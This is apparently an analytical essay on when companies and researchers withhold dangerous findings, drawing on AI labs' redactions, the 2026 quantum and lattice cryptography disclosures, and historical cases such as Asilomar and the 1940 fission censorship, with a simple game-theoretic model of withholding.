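One test is whether a company withholds only what could help someone cause harm. OpenAI does badly on this test because it withheld almost everything about how it built GPT-4 without identifying a dangerous part. DeepMind also does badly if it did block unflattering comparisons, since these would not help anyone cause harm.

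Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge, because only METR and the company know what they cover, and METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. The August report counts against Anthropic, because a rival would learn very little about how to speed up its research from reading that Anthropic's own speed-up might exceed two. On the other hand, Anthropic let METR publish its criticism, based on figures from the private report, that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

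None of the three companies tied the end of its restriction to the danger. DeepMind's six-month delay applied to "strategic" papers in general, so it looks like a head start over competitors. OpenAI gave no date or condition for releasing GPT-4's details. Anyone can now download much stronger models, so if OpenAI still keeps those details secret, it needs a reason other than safety. Anthropic is reviewing its decision but has not explained what would change it.

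Anthropic does best on the question of who is told. It showed METR the evidence, and had done something similar a year earlier, when it provided drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) so that METR could see what readers would miss. It also gave Google, a competitor, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that Google could repair its software. Giving a competitor access is good evidence of a security motive for restricting the model, but weaker evidence of one for the redactions.

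OpenAI planned to give further details of GPT-4 to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness, but did not name them.

White's refusal is the weak point in Anthropic's case. White offered Byrne's committee no confidential briefing, whereas Inman, the NSA director who wanted limits on cryptography papers, had at least suggested that a congressional intelligence committee could examine his secret evidence. A business committee may not be a safe place for such material, but METR has proposed, according to PulseAugur, that companies share sensitive information about risks with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries when they cannot publish it. METR acknowledged that disclosure might leak competitive information or discourage developers from looking for risks.

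Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them because he thought the report would not have been released without them. He also supported a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Letting officials read the material confidentially would largely address the concern that disclosure would help other developers. If a company still refused, commercial secrecy would be a more likely explanation than security.

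Outsiders can rarely tell directly whether commercial value matters in a company's decision to withhold information, but they can compare how the company treats different subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. It states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Anthropic redacted far more when the subject was how to build better models faster.

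This pattern fits both a commercial motive and a sincere fear of speeding up the race. The test cannot separate the two here, because any knowledge that speeds up AI development is valuable to an AI company. It works better for knowledge that an AI company could not easily sell, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

In her letter, White gave commercial sensitivity as a separate reason for the redactions, so Anthropic would probably have redacted much of the material even if it had posed no danger. The safety reason may still be true, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have been enough on its own.

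### Whether companies owe anyone publications

One reply is that none of this matters, because a private company has no duty to publish. It pays for the research, its employees know the terms, and keeping trade secrets is normal in other industries. CSPaper's *What DeepMind's 6-Month Paper Embargo Tells Us About Big Tech's AI Future* attributes a blunt version of this view to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. He supposedly told staff that DeepMind was "a company, not a university campus" and that anyone who wanted a campus was free to leave.

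This is a good defence of keeping most training methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding evidence about safety. Ioannidis and his colleagues did not expect health start-ups to put excessive resources into peer-reviewed papers, but they wanted more openness where products would affect patients' health. By the same reasoning, an AI company can keep a cheaper training method to itself but should provide evidence when it tells the public that a model is safe. Google had also promised to report on its models, so it was obliged to publish the Gemini model card whether or not companies have a general duty to publish.

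Universities also cannot easily fill the gaps companies leave. Eastwood, writing for MIT Sloan, describes research showing that academia and industry did roughly equal shares of AI research until the early 2000s. Industry has since taken the lead because it has more computing power and data, which also help it hire talent. If companies stop publishing on a subject that needs their largest models, outside researchers may be unable to study it.

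A company's motive for withholding research matters even if it has no duty to publish. A company that calls something a trade secret is only claiming a right that most businesses have, but one that says publication would be dangerous is asking the public to believe a factual claim and to give it credit for restraint. It should therefore let someone independent check the danger and report whether the restriction is broader than necessary.

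## Telling the government but not the public: cryptographic findings in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and decided not to publish their methods. This let officials, but not the public, check the danger. Earlier that year Google had chosen a different compromise, publishing a proof that it had found a way for a quantum computer to break a widely used form of cryptography with fewer computing resources than earlier methods needed, while keeping the method secret.

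### Why a weakness in mathematics is hard to disclose

The standard procedure in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, describe this as a compromise between two older positions. Supporters of "no disclosure" thought that publishing a flaw gave attackers instructions. Supporters of "full disclosure" answered that people can protect themselves only from flaws they know about, and that publicity makes companies fix them. Google's security team Project Zero sets strict deadlines, so a company cannot keep a flaw secret by never repairing it.

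Publication is part of the procedure for disclosing a vulnerability. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) notes that good practice is to publish the technical details about 30 days after a patch comes out. By then many users have installed the patch, and defenders can use the details.

All this suits a software bug, which has a known maker and a patch that removes it. But when the weakness is in the mathematics behind a cryptographic system, thousands of organisations may have built the same algorithm into their products. No patch can make the underlying mathematical problem hard to solve again, so they have to replace the algorithm with one that relies on different mathematics. Some equipment has its cryptography built in for its whole working life, as Sabin (2026) explains in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*. Replacing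 the algorithm also does not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later.

Bitcoin is an extreme case because only the holder of a coin's secret key can move it to a safer system, and many owners have lost their keys. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoins could be vulnerable to a quantum attack.

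Coordinated disclosure allows longer delays for flaws that are hard to fix, such as those in computer chips or technical standards. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, argued that this justified withholding their attack. But a delay of years with no end date is hard to distinguish from not disclosing the flaw at all.

### Google's hidden quantum attack

The attack was on elliptic curve cryptography, in which a private key is a very large number, k. The public key is a point, Q, on a mathematical curve, which the owner calculates by adding a fixed point, P, to itself k times. This is written Q = [k]P. A computer can calculate Q from k quickly, but ordinary computers have no practical way to work back from Q to k. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, a method known since 1994. Nobody has built such a machine yet, so defenders want to know how large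 it would have to be.

On 31 March Google announced new estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. An attack would need either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a unit of quantum memory protected against errors, and a Toffoli gate is an operation whose count largely determines how long the attack takes. Babbush and colleagues calculated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a private key in about nine minutes if it did half the work in advance. An earlier estimate required nearly 20 times as many physical qubits.

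The saving came from a better circuit, or sequence of quantum operations, for adding two points on the curve. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, shows how the cost of this one step determines the cost of the whole attack. Shor's algorithm works through two 256-bit numbers. Taking 16 bits at a time gives 32 point additions, and shortcuts remove four of them. If one addition takes A Toffoli gates, and looking up the necessary values takes another 3 × 2^16, the total is:

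28 × (3 × 2^16 + A)

Google's faster circuit needed about 2.1 million Toffoli gates per point addition, or roughly 64 million in all, which is within the announced limit of 70 million. Google therefore only had to prove that it had a circuit of this size for a single point addition.

Google's researchers had previously published such circuits in full. Craig Gidney, who designed the new circuit, recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that this time colleagues questioned whether publishing was wise. Gidney thought it possible but not likely that powerful enough quantum computers would exist within years, and some companies might not replace their cryptography in time. Babbush and colleagues concluded that it was now "prudent to stop publishing details" of improved quantum attacks. Google also consulted the US government.

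Publishing the estimates without evidence would have created another problem. A cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so a false claim that someone could break it might do real damage. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It worked as follows:

1. Google wrote a public program that reads a circuit and counts its qubits and gates.
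2. The program tests the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and stops if it gets one wrong. A digital fingerprint of the circuit determines these inputs, so Google could not simply choose easy ones.
3. Google ran the program on its secret circuit, using software that produces a certificate showing that the program ran to the end.
4. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the circuit.

Researchers had suggested zero-knowledge proofs for disclosing security flaws before, but Babbush and colleagues knew only of demonstrations on flaws that were already public.

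Google's proof turned out to be flawed. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits found two mistakes in the public program. One let a circuit use Toffoli gates without the program counting them, and the other let a circuit erase a qubit in a way that real quantum circuits cannot. Ryan used both to produce a certificate that Google's software accepted, for a supposed circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Such a circuit would have been much better than Google's.

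Trail of Bits published the forgery on 17 April, after Google had corrected the program. The mistakes did not affect Google's scientific claims or reveal the secret circuits, but they showed that a zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in scientific experts with trust in software, which can also be wrong. Ryan found the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program with clear instructions. Outsiders still could not examine the circuits.

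### How the circuits came out

Google's algorithm stayed secret for about two months, not the few days that Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*. On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published complete circuits with similar resource requirements, and Gidney confirmed the same day that the key ideas were the same as Google's.

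A few months before the March announcement, Google's team had published a space-saving way to multiply numbers in a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the most computationally demanding part of adding points on an elliptic curve, so the published method offered a clue to the secret circuits without anyone leaking or stealing them. Gidney wrote that the team knew anyone could read its earlier papers and "put two and two together", and had not expected the circuits to stay secret through the year.

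Other researchers soon improved on both designs. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports the results of an open challenge to find circuits that need fewer resources. The table compares its best-balanced result with the earlier ones, although the counting methods differ slightly.

| Circuit | Date | Qubits | Toffoli gates per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | March 2026 | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
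| Google, fewest gates | March 2026 | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | June 2026 | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | June 2026 | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| *ECDSA.Fail* | September 2026 | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Gidney gave three reasons to expect this kind of secrecy to fail even without the earlier papers. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that a little publicity can greatly increase the number of people working on it. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Finally, the announcement identifies the people who know the secret, so criminals or governments know whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

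The timing gives some support to his argument. The multiplication technique was in print for months before the announcement without anyone publishing a similar circuit, and Schrottenloher published one within about two months after the announcement. This is only one case, though, and Schrottenloher already worked on the problem, so he might have succeeded anyway.

Google had urged other research teams to withhold the details of their attacks in the same way. If they had agreed, withholding would have become the default for this kind of research, and the openness norm would have broken in this field. Schrottenloher instead followed the older practice of making results fully reproducible and also published his code, so Google's decision bent the norm without breaking it.

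Justin Drake, who co-wrote Google's paper, expected more secrecy. *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes his warning that researchers would withhold the best algorithms for moral or commercial reasons, or because of government pressure.

### The lattice papers

The usual answer to the quantum threat is post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Several American standards for it use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical problem is to recover secret numbers from equations that contain small random errors. Designers can make these systems more efficient by giving the lattice a repeating structure, but an attacker may be able to exploit that structure.

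On 30 November Anthropic published papers on results that its unreleased models had found about lattices. It had shared the results two weeks earlier with several outside cryptographers, who belong to the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). It had also shown the results to the US government. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day as the papers.

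The main result was a quantum attack that takes quasi-polynomial time on some structured lattices. As the system gets larger, the work needed to break it grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. A simple example of quasi-polynomial growth is n^(log n). With logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 512 to 1,024 raises this from 2^81 to 2^100, while the exponential function 2^n rises from 2^512 to 2^1,024. Making the system larger therefore adds far less security against a quasi-polynomial attack than against an exponential one.

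The attack did not threaten the existing standards. At the sizes people use, it would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because much smaller quantum computers could break the older systems. It also wanted standards bodies to approve more systems based on different mathematics, so that users would have alternatives if someone improved the attack, as the group expected. Publication was useful because organisations were still choosing their replacements and could take the doubts about structured lattices into account.

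Before the papers appeared, there were rumours of an AI breakthrough in codebreaking, and many people expected something worse than what was published. The security expert Bruce Schneier said he had no inside knowledge, but warned in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026) that a result can astonish cryptographers without breaking the encryption on any real traffic. After publication, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, had to explain that the attack did not break lattice-based cryptography.

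The lattice results were handled much like an ordinary coordinated disclosure. Experts outside the company had time to assess the danger, the delay was short, and anyone could then read the papers.

### What the agencies and companies confirmed

Two days later, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to those systems.

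The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to find and remove several methods that the government had not approved for those networks, but did not say that anyone had broken those methods. It did not name the companies or the affected algorithms, and for a few days people could not tell whether the warning was about the lattice papers.

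On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI answered that question in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government, consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

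Anthropic therefore made two different decisions about cryptographic findings within a few weeks.

| | Lattice results | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What they affect | Some post-quantum cryptography | Some cryptography that protects the internet now |
| Danger when announced | Far from practical | Not immediate, according to the companies and agencies |
| Who saw them before the announcement | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
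| What the public received | The full papers | A short statement |
| When the rest will appear | Already published | No date or condition given |

The difference makes sense as a security measure. An attacker could not use the lattice attack in its current form, but might be able to use a weakness in cryptography that people already rely on. Anthropic also had little obvious commercial reason to hide the weaknesses, since publishing them would have brought it a lot of attention.

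Leaving out independent reviewers is harder to justify. The companies' statement mentions no review by outside cryptographers, although Anthropic had just arranged one privately for the lattice papers. It also mentions no other government, even though people in every country use the same internet.

### What unnamed sources reported

The accounts of what the NSA asked for come almost entirely from people whom reporters did not name. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a *New York Times* article of 3 December. According to that article, the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

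The Jerusalem Post's *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, a Reuters story first published on 6 December, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

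The same people said that the NSA was considering three stricter measures:

- AI company staff would need US government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant codebreaking results.

The agency had shared these proposals with the companies. Reuters could not find out whether they would become formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Reuters said a clearance requirement could be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions.

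Axios published its own account the same day. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the three companies had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei agrees that the government asked for a pause but, unlike the other report, says it was unclear whether every company complied. He also writes that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models, which he describes as "like a secret regulatory regime".

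On-the-record statements support part of this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine how companies do such sensitive work and "who sees what when". In their joint statement, the companies said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This resembles one of the reported proposals. But they neither confirmed nor denied a pause, and they defended testing their models for codebreaking ability on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

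Anthropic published the lattice papers on 30 November, but it may still have paused research in October, as reported. It may have found the results before the pause, or the pause may have covered only some of its research.

If the reports are accurate, the pause was a moratorium on experiments, not just a restriction on publishing. But the NSA made its request in private, while the biologists of 1974 had published theirs. Cryptographers outside the companies could not tell what the pause covered or what would end it, and could not object until reporters found out about it.

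### Testing the case for withholding

The companies explained only part of their reasoning. A complete argument for withholding the weaknesses needs five premises:

1. Someone who learned the methods could do grave harm.
2. Defenders need time, and can use it without knowing the methods.
3. Nobody else will find the weaknesses soon.
4. The people who know the methods can keep them secret.
5. Announcing that the weaknesses exist gives little away.

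Weaknesses in cryptography could plausibly cause grave harm, because cryptography protects payments, private messages and trade secrets. How much harm these particular weaknesses could do is much less clear. Cryptographers design systems expecting attacks to improve, so even a serious weakness may leave a large margin of safety. The agencies and companies both said there was no immediate threat, but no outsider can check this or find out how soon it might change.

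Defenders need time. An executive order that President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. In March, Google recommended a 2029 deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own transitions to the first half of 2027.

Defenders can also start moving to the new standards without knowing the methods, because the companies say these standards do not share the weaknesses. This is the strongest argument for withholding the methods. But an organisation with thousands of systems has to decide which to replace first, and the public statements do not identify the algorithms at risk. Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuit for their quantum attack but thought it essential to publish the resources the attack would need, because people who overestimate those resources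 may decide to wait.

A vague warning can also do damage. According to the Reuters story, the 2 December announcement caused a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin. In March, Google had tried to avoid such alarm by proving its claim and explaining which parts of cryptocurrencies were safe. The agencies offered no comparable evidence, so investors could not tell whether their fears were justified.

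The assumption that nobody else will find the weaknesses soon is doubtful. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses in recent months. They did not say whether they had found the same ones, but at least two companies clearly had models capable of such work. Both companies also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. The best Chinese open-weight models, for example, were only months behind.

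On the other hand, the weaknesses had always existed and no one had published them before. That is less reassuring now that people no longer do all the searching. The Google case is also an imperfect guide, because the main idea behind its circuits had already been published. Withholding could plausibly give a head start of some months, but not one lasting until 2030 or 2035. It therefore mostly helps organisations that replace their cryptography quickly.

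The methods may also be difficult to keep secret. A mathematical argument can be short enough for one person to remember, whereas stealing a model's weights requires copying an enormous file. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models. They need to protect the models as well as the results because someone could use a stolen model to search for the same weaknesses.

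Gidney wrote that to keep one secret "you have to keep another", because results often share techniques. Google would have had to withhold its earlier paper on multiplication to protect its elliptic curve circuits. A company that wants to hide a method of attack for years may also have to withhold harmless results that use the same mathematics.

The announcement probably gave away less than Google's. Google named the curve and stated exactly how many qubits and gates its circuits used, so other researchers knew what to aim for. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no such target, but they told every capable laboratory that AI could find weaknesses in cryptography now in use, which may be enough to make others look for them.

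Saying nothing would also have been risky. Rumours had started before the agencies spoke, and Drake had warned that a sudden absence of academic papers would itself be a sign, as the silence about fission had been to Flerov in 1942. Without a public warning, many organisations would have had less reason to hurry. Announcing the weaknesses was probably right, even if it shortened the time before someone else finds them.

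These premises support withholding the methods for some months while the most important systems change over, but not indefinitely. The chance that someone else has found or stolen the methods keeps rising, and cryptographers cannot learn from them in the meantime. The companies could have set a date for reviewing the decision without revealing anything about the weaknesses.

### Objections to slowing research and to a state monopoly

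A pause in research is harder to defend than a delay in publishing. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, supported careful disclosure and closer cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, but opposed slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser, 2026). She argued that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it. She also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things, because nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few AI companies.

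Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her with approval in their joint statement. If the reports of a pause are true, at least some of the two companies' own research was on hold at the time.

There is a reply to Goldwasser. A pause protects against theft better than secrecy does, because nobody can steal a method that hasn't been found. This would be a good reason to pause if the leading companies were years ahead of everyone else. If they are only months ahead, a long pause mainly gives others time to find the weaknesses first, and American defenders would then learn about them from an attack.

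A broad pause could also make the new cryptography less safe. Governments are asking organisations to move to systems based partly on structured lattices, and Anthropic's models found a reason to trust those lattices less in the long run. If the company had stopped all such research a year earlier, many organisations might have finished the move before learning this. CIRG welcomed this kind of research from AI companies, provided they disclosed the results responsibly.

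The proposed first look may delay repairs, because the NSA also breaks foreign codes and may want to use a weakness that everyone else would want to repair. Authors could ignore the agency's advice under the voluntary scheme of the 1980s, but Reuters does not say whether the NSA could now stop a company from publishing after the first look. If it could do so with no deadline or outside appeal, the openness norm would break for AI research on cryptography, because every significant result would need the agency's permission.

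The NSA also could not control the whole field. *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026, The Next Web) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Clearances would bind people at American AI companies, but much of the relevant expertise is elsewhere. Schrottenloher, working in Rennes, reconstructed Google's circuits from published papers, and no American clearance rule would have stopped him.

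## When researchers accept restrictions

In 2026 Google urged other teams to keep the details of their quantum attacks secret, but Schrottenloher published his anyway. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to stop certain experiments, and no violation came to light. Neither Google nor Berg's group could punish anyone who refused, so fear of punishment by them can't explain why only Berg's request worked.

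### Seven candidate conditions

Researchers may be more likely to accept a restriction when:

1. most of the leading researchers in the field believe that the result or experiment could do serious harm;
2. only a few groups could produce the result, and the organisers know who they are;
3. the researchers trust the person or body that brings them together;
4. the researchers can name an adversary that would plausibly use the result;
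5. those who comply keep their claim to credit and do not fall behind in their careers;
6. the restriction covers specific results or experiments and ends on a set date or after a set event;
7. the researchers expect a government or another outsider to impose something harsher if they refuse.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* compares six cases, including Szilard's campaign and Asilomar, and arrives at a similar list. It finds self-governance more likely when the risk is obvious, the government might otherwise step in, the field is small, and credentialed scientists support the effort. It adds another factor, support from gatekeepers such as journals. The editor of the *Physical Review* did help in 1940, but gatekeepers help enforce a restriction rather than give authors a reason to accept it.

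### The conditions and the cases

In seven of the cases, researchers or editors were free to refuse. They accepted four of the restrictions:

- Fission 1940: American editors held back papers that Gregory Breit's committee considered dangerous.
- DNA 1974: biologists put off two types of experiment for seven months.
- Cryptography 1981: authors agreed to show the NSA their papers, but could ignore its advice.
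- Influenza pause 2012: researchers stopped experiments on making H5N1 more transmissible for a year.

The other three failed:

- Fission 1939: Joliot's group in Paris published in spite of Szilard's appeal.
- Influenza redaction 2012: the journals agreed in principle to leave out details, but experts meeting at the WHO rejected the plan and it collapsed.
- Quantum circuits 2026: Schrottenloher published the kind of circuit Google had kept secret.

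The list excludes the staged release of GPT-2 and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld, because employers made those decisions and their researchers may have had little choice.

The table omits a case from a row if the condition was absent and the restriction failed, or if the evidence is unclear.

| Condition | Present, and researchers accepted | Present, but the restriction failed | Absent, but researchers accepted |
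|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the hazard | Fission 1940, DNA 1974 | None | Cryptography 1981, influenza pause 2012 |
| Few groups | All four | All three | None |
| Trusted convener | All four | Influenza redaction 2012 | None |
| Adversary in view | Fission 1940, cryptography 1981 | Fission 1939 | DNA 1974, influenza pause 2012 |
| Credit and careers protected | All four, though only partly in 1940 | All three, though only partly in 1939 | None |
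| Narrow, with an end | DNA 1974, cryptography 1981, influenza pause 2012 | None | Fission 1940 |
| Harsher alternative | Cryptography 1981, influenza pause 2012 | Influenza redaction 2012 | DNA 1974 |

Some of these entries are debatable. Cryptographers distrusted the NSA, for example, but an association of universities convened the group that designed the scheme.

The cases best fit the view that researchers accept restrictions that are narrow and temporary. None of the three failed restrictions had an end date. Researchers accepted only one restriction without an end date, the 1940 censorship of fission papers, and physicists at the time expected it to end with the war.

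Researchers also seem more willing to accept restrictions when someone they trust brings them together. Breit and Berg had a standing among their colleagues that Szilard lacked. The influenza redaction plan shows that a respected board is not enough if nobody can make its proposal work.

In all seven cases, few groups were involved and researchers who complied lost little credit, so neither condition can explain why some restrictions failed. Both may still be necessary for a restriction to succeed. Organisers may not try to persuade a field with thousands of capable laboratories, in which case the record would contain no such attempts.

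Either belief in the hazard or fear of outside control seems to be enough for researchers to accept restrictions. Leading researchers were worried about the hazard in 1940 and 1974. In 1981 and 2012, many of them thought the danger was exaggerated, but governments were considering their own controls. Belief in the hazard had limits even at Asilomar, where, according to Quartz, Berg observed that scientists acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own.

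Researchers could be persuaded to accept restrictions without an adversary in mind, as biologists persuaded their colleagues in 1974. Nor was an adversary always enough, since Szilard failed in 1939 even though he had Nazi Germany in mind. However, physicists did not accept near-total censorship of one subject until German troops were overrunning France, so an adversary may matter most when the restriction is severe.

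The cases also suggest that, regardless of the seven conditions, researchers may find a moratorium on experiments easier to accept than secrecy. Both moratoria succeeded, and all three failures concerned publication. A moratorium also stops rivals, and nobody has to hide a finished result.

### A simple model of withholding

A simple calculation shows how several of these conditions could work together. Suppose a group has a dangerous result and must decide whether to publish it without knowing what other groups will do. Publishing counts as zero, and the model measures the other outcomes against it:

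- B is the group's net gain if everyone withholds. It includes the harm avoided, minus whatever credit the group gives up.
- L is the group's loss if it withholds and another group publishes. The harm happens anyway, and the other group gets the credit.
- q is the chance that all the other groups withhold.

On average, withholding is worth:

qB − (1 − q)L

This is greater than zero, so withholding is the better choice, when:

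q > L/(B + L)

Now let L = 1 and suppose there are two other groups, each 80% likely to comply. If they decide independently, the chance that both withhold is 0.8 × 0.8, so q = 0.64.

| | Large gain | Small gain |
|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 0.5 |
| Threshold for q | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/1.5 = 0.67 |
| Average value of withholding | 0.64 × 3 − 0.36 × 1 = 1.56 | 0.64 × 0.5 − 0.36 × 1 = −0.04 |
| Better choice | Withhold | Publish |

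The number of groups matters a great deal because one defector is enough to reveal the result. At B = 3, withholding is still the better choice with six other groups, since q, the chance that all of them withhold, is 0.8^6, or about 0.26. With a seventh, q falls to 0.21 and publishing becomes the better choice, although every group is as reliable as before. At B = 0.5, withholding is the better choice only when there is just one other group.

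The remaining conditions also affect B, q and L. Believing in the hazard and having a specific adversary in mind both raise B. A trusted convener raises q, because it gives each group more reason to expect the others to comply. Protecting credit lowers L, and so does setting an end date, because the group can publish later. If a journal records when it received a paper and this halves L to 0.5, the threshold at B = 0.5 falls from 0.67 to 0.5, and withholding becomes the better choice.

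The threat of harsher control raises B. Suppose that if any group published, the government would pass a law that left every group worse off by 0.2. Avoiding the law would then raise B from 0.5 to 0.7 and lower the threshold to 0.59, which is also below 0.64.

The model helps explain Joliot's decision in 1939. His group believed that laboratories everywhere were about to publish, which put q close to zero. If q is 0.05, withholding is worthwhile only when B is more than 19 times as large as L. A group with that belief could take the danger seriously and still publish. The belief was wrong, so a convincing account of who was working on the problem might have done more to change the decision than another warning about bombs.

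### What the model leaves out

The model treats B as the group's own gain, but avoiding a catastrophe mostly benefits other people, while L falls mainly on the researchers. A selfish group would therefore have a much smaller B than one that cared about the public. Even two well-meaning groups could value B differently because nobody can measure the danger precisely.

Disagreement among researchers about whether a result is safe to publish makes publication more likely. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that if several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best, even if they all want only to do good. Suppose that publishing a result would be harmful and that five groups have it, each with an independent 10% chance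 of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" to discourage people from acting alone. Its drawback for science is that, if most of a field exaggerates a danger, the principle would discourage publication by the one group that had correctly judged the result safe.

The calculation also assumes that groups decide independently, but in practice they talk to and watch each other. If the two other groups in the example always made the same choice, q would be 0.8 instead of 0.64, and withholding would be the better choice even at B = 0.5. A public promise to withhold might also persuade others to do the same, an effect the model omits because q is fixed.

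However, one group's restraint may only partly persuade others to follow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race to develop AI, not decisions about publishing. In its baseline, every laboratory devotes 50% of its effort to research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one laboratory cuts its share to 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but one group's silence could similarly achieve less than an agreement covering the whole field.

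The model includes only two choices, but real groups can also delay, redact or privately share a result. These options usually reduce both B and L. A short delay, for example, is a minor setback for the authors, but it protects people only if they use the time to prepare.

### What life scientists say they would accept

Surveys show more directly what researchers think of restrictions, though not what they would do under pressure. Between August and October 2007, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) emailed a questionnaire about dual-use research to 10,000 of its members in the life sciences. The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) reports that 1,570 of them (about 16%) completed it, and warns against generalising from these respondents to all American life scientists.

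| Proposal | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Lead researchers should make the first assessment of their own work's dual-use potential | 87% |
| Professional societies should have codes of conduct for dual-use research | 82% |
| Journals should have policies on publishing dual-use research | 57% |
| Access to specific biological agents or toxins should be more restricted | 47% |
| Findings should be classified based on their dual-use potential | 28% |
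| Dual-use research needs more federal oversight | 26% |
| Some methods or findings should be altered or removed before publication or presentation | 22% |
| "There should be restrictions on publication of findings based on their dual use potential" | 21% |

Support was high for measures that left decisions to scientists and low for limits on what they could publish. The wording probably affected some answers, since more people supported classifying findings than restricting publication, even though a classified finding cannot appear in an ordinary journal either.

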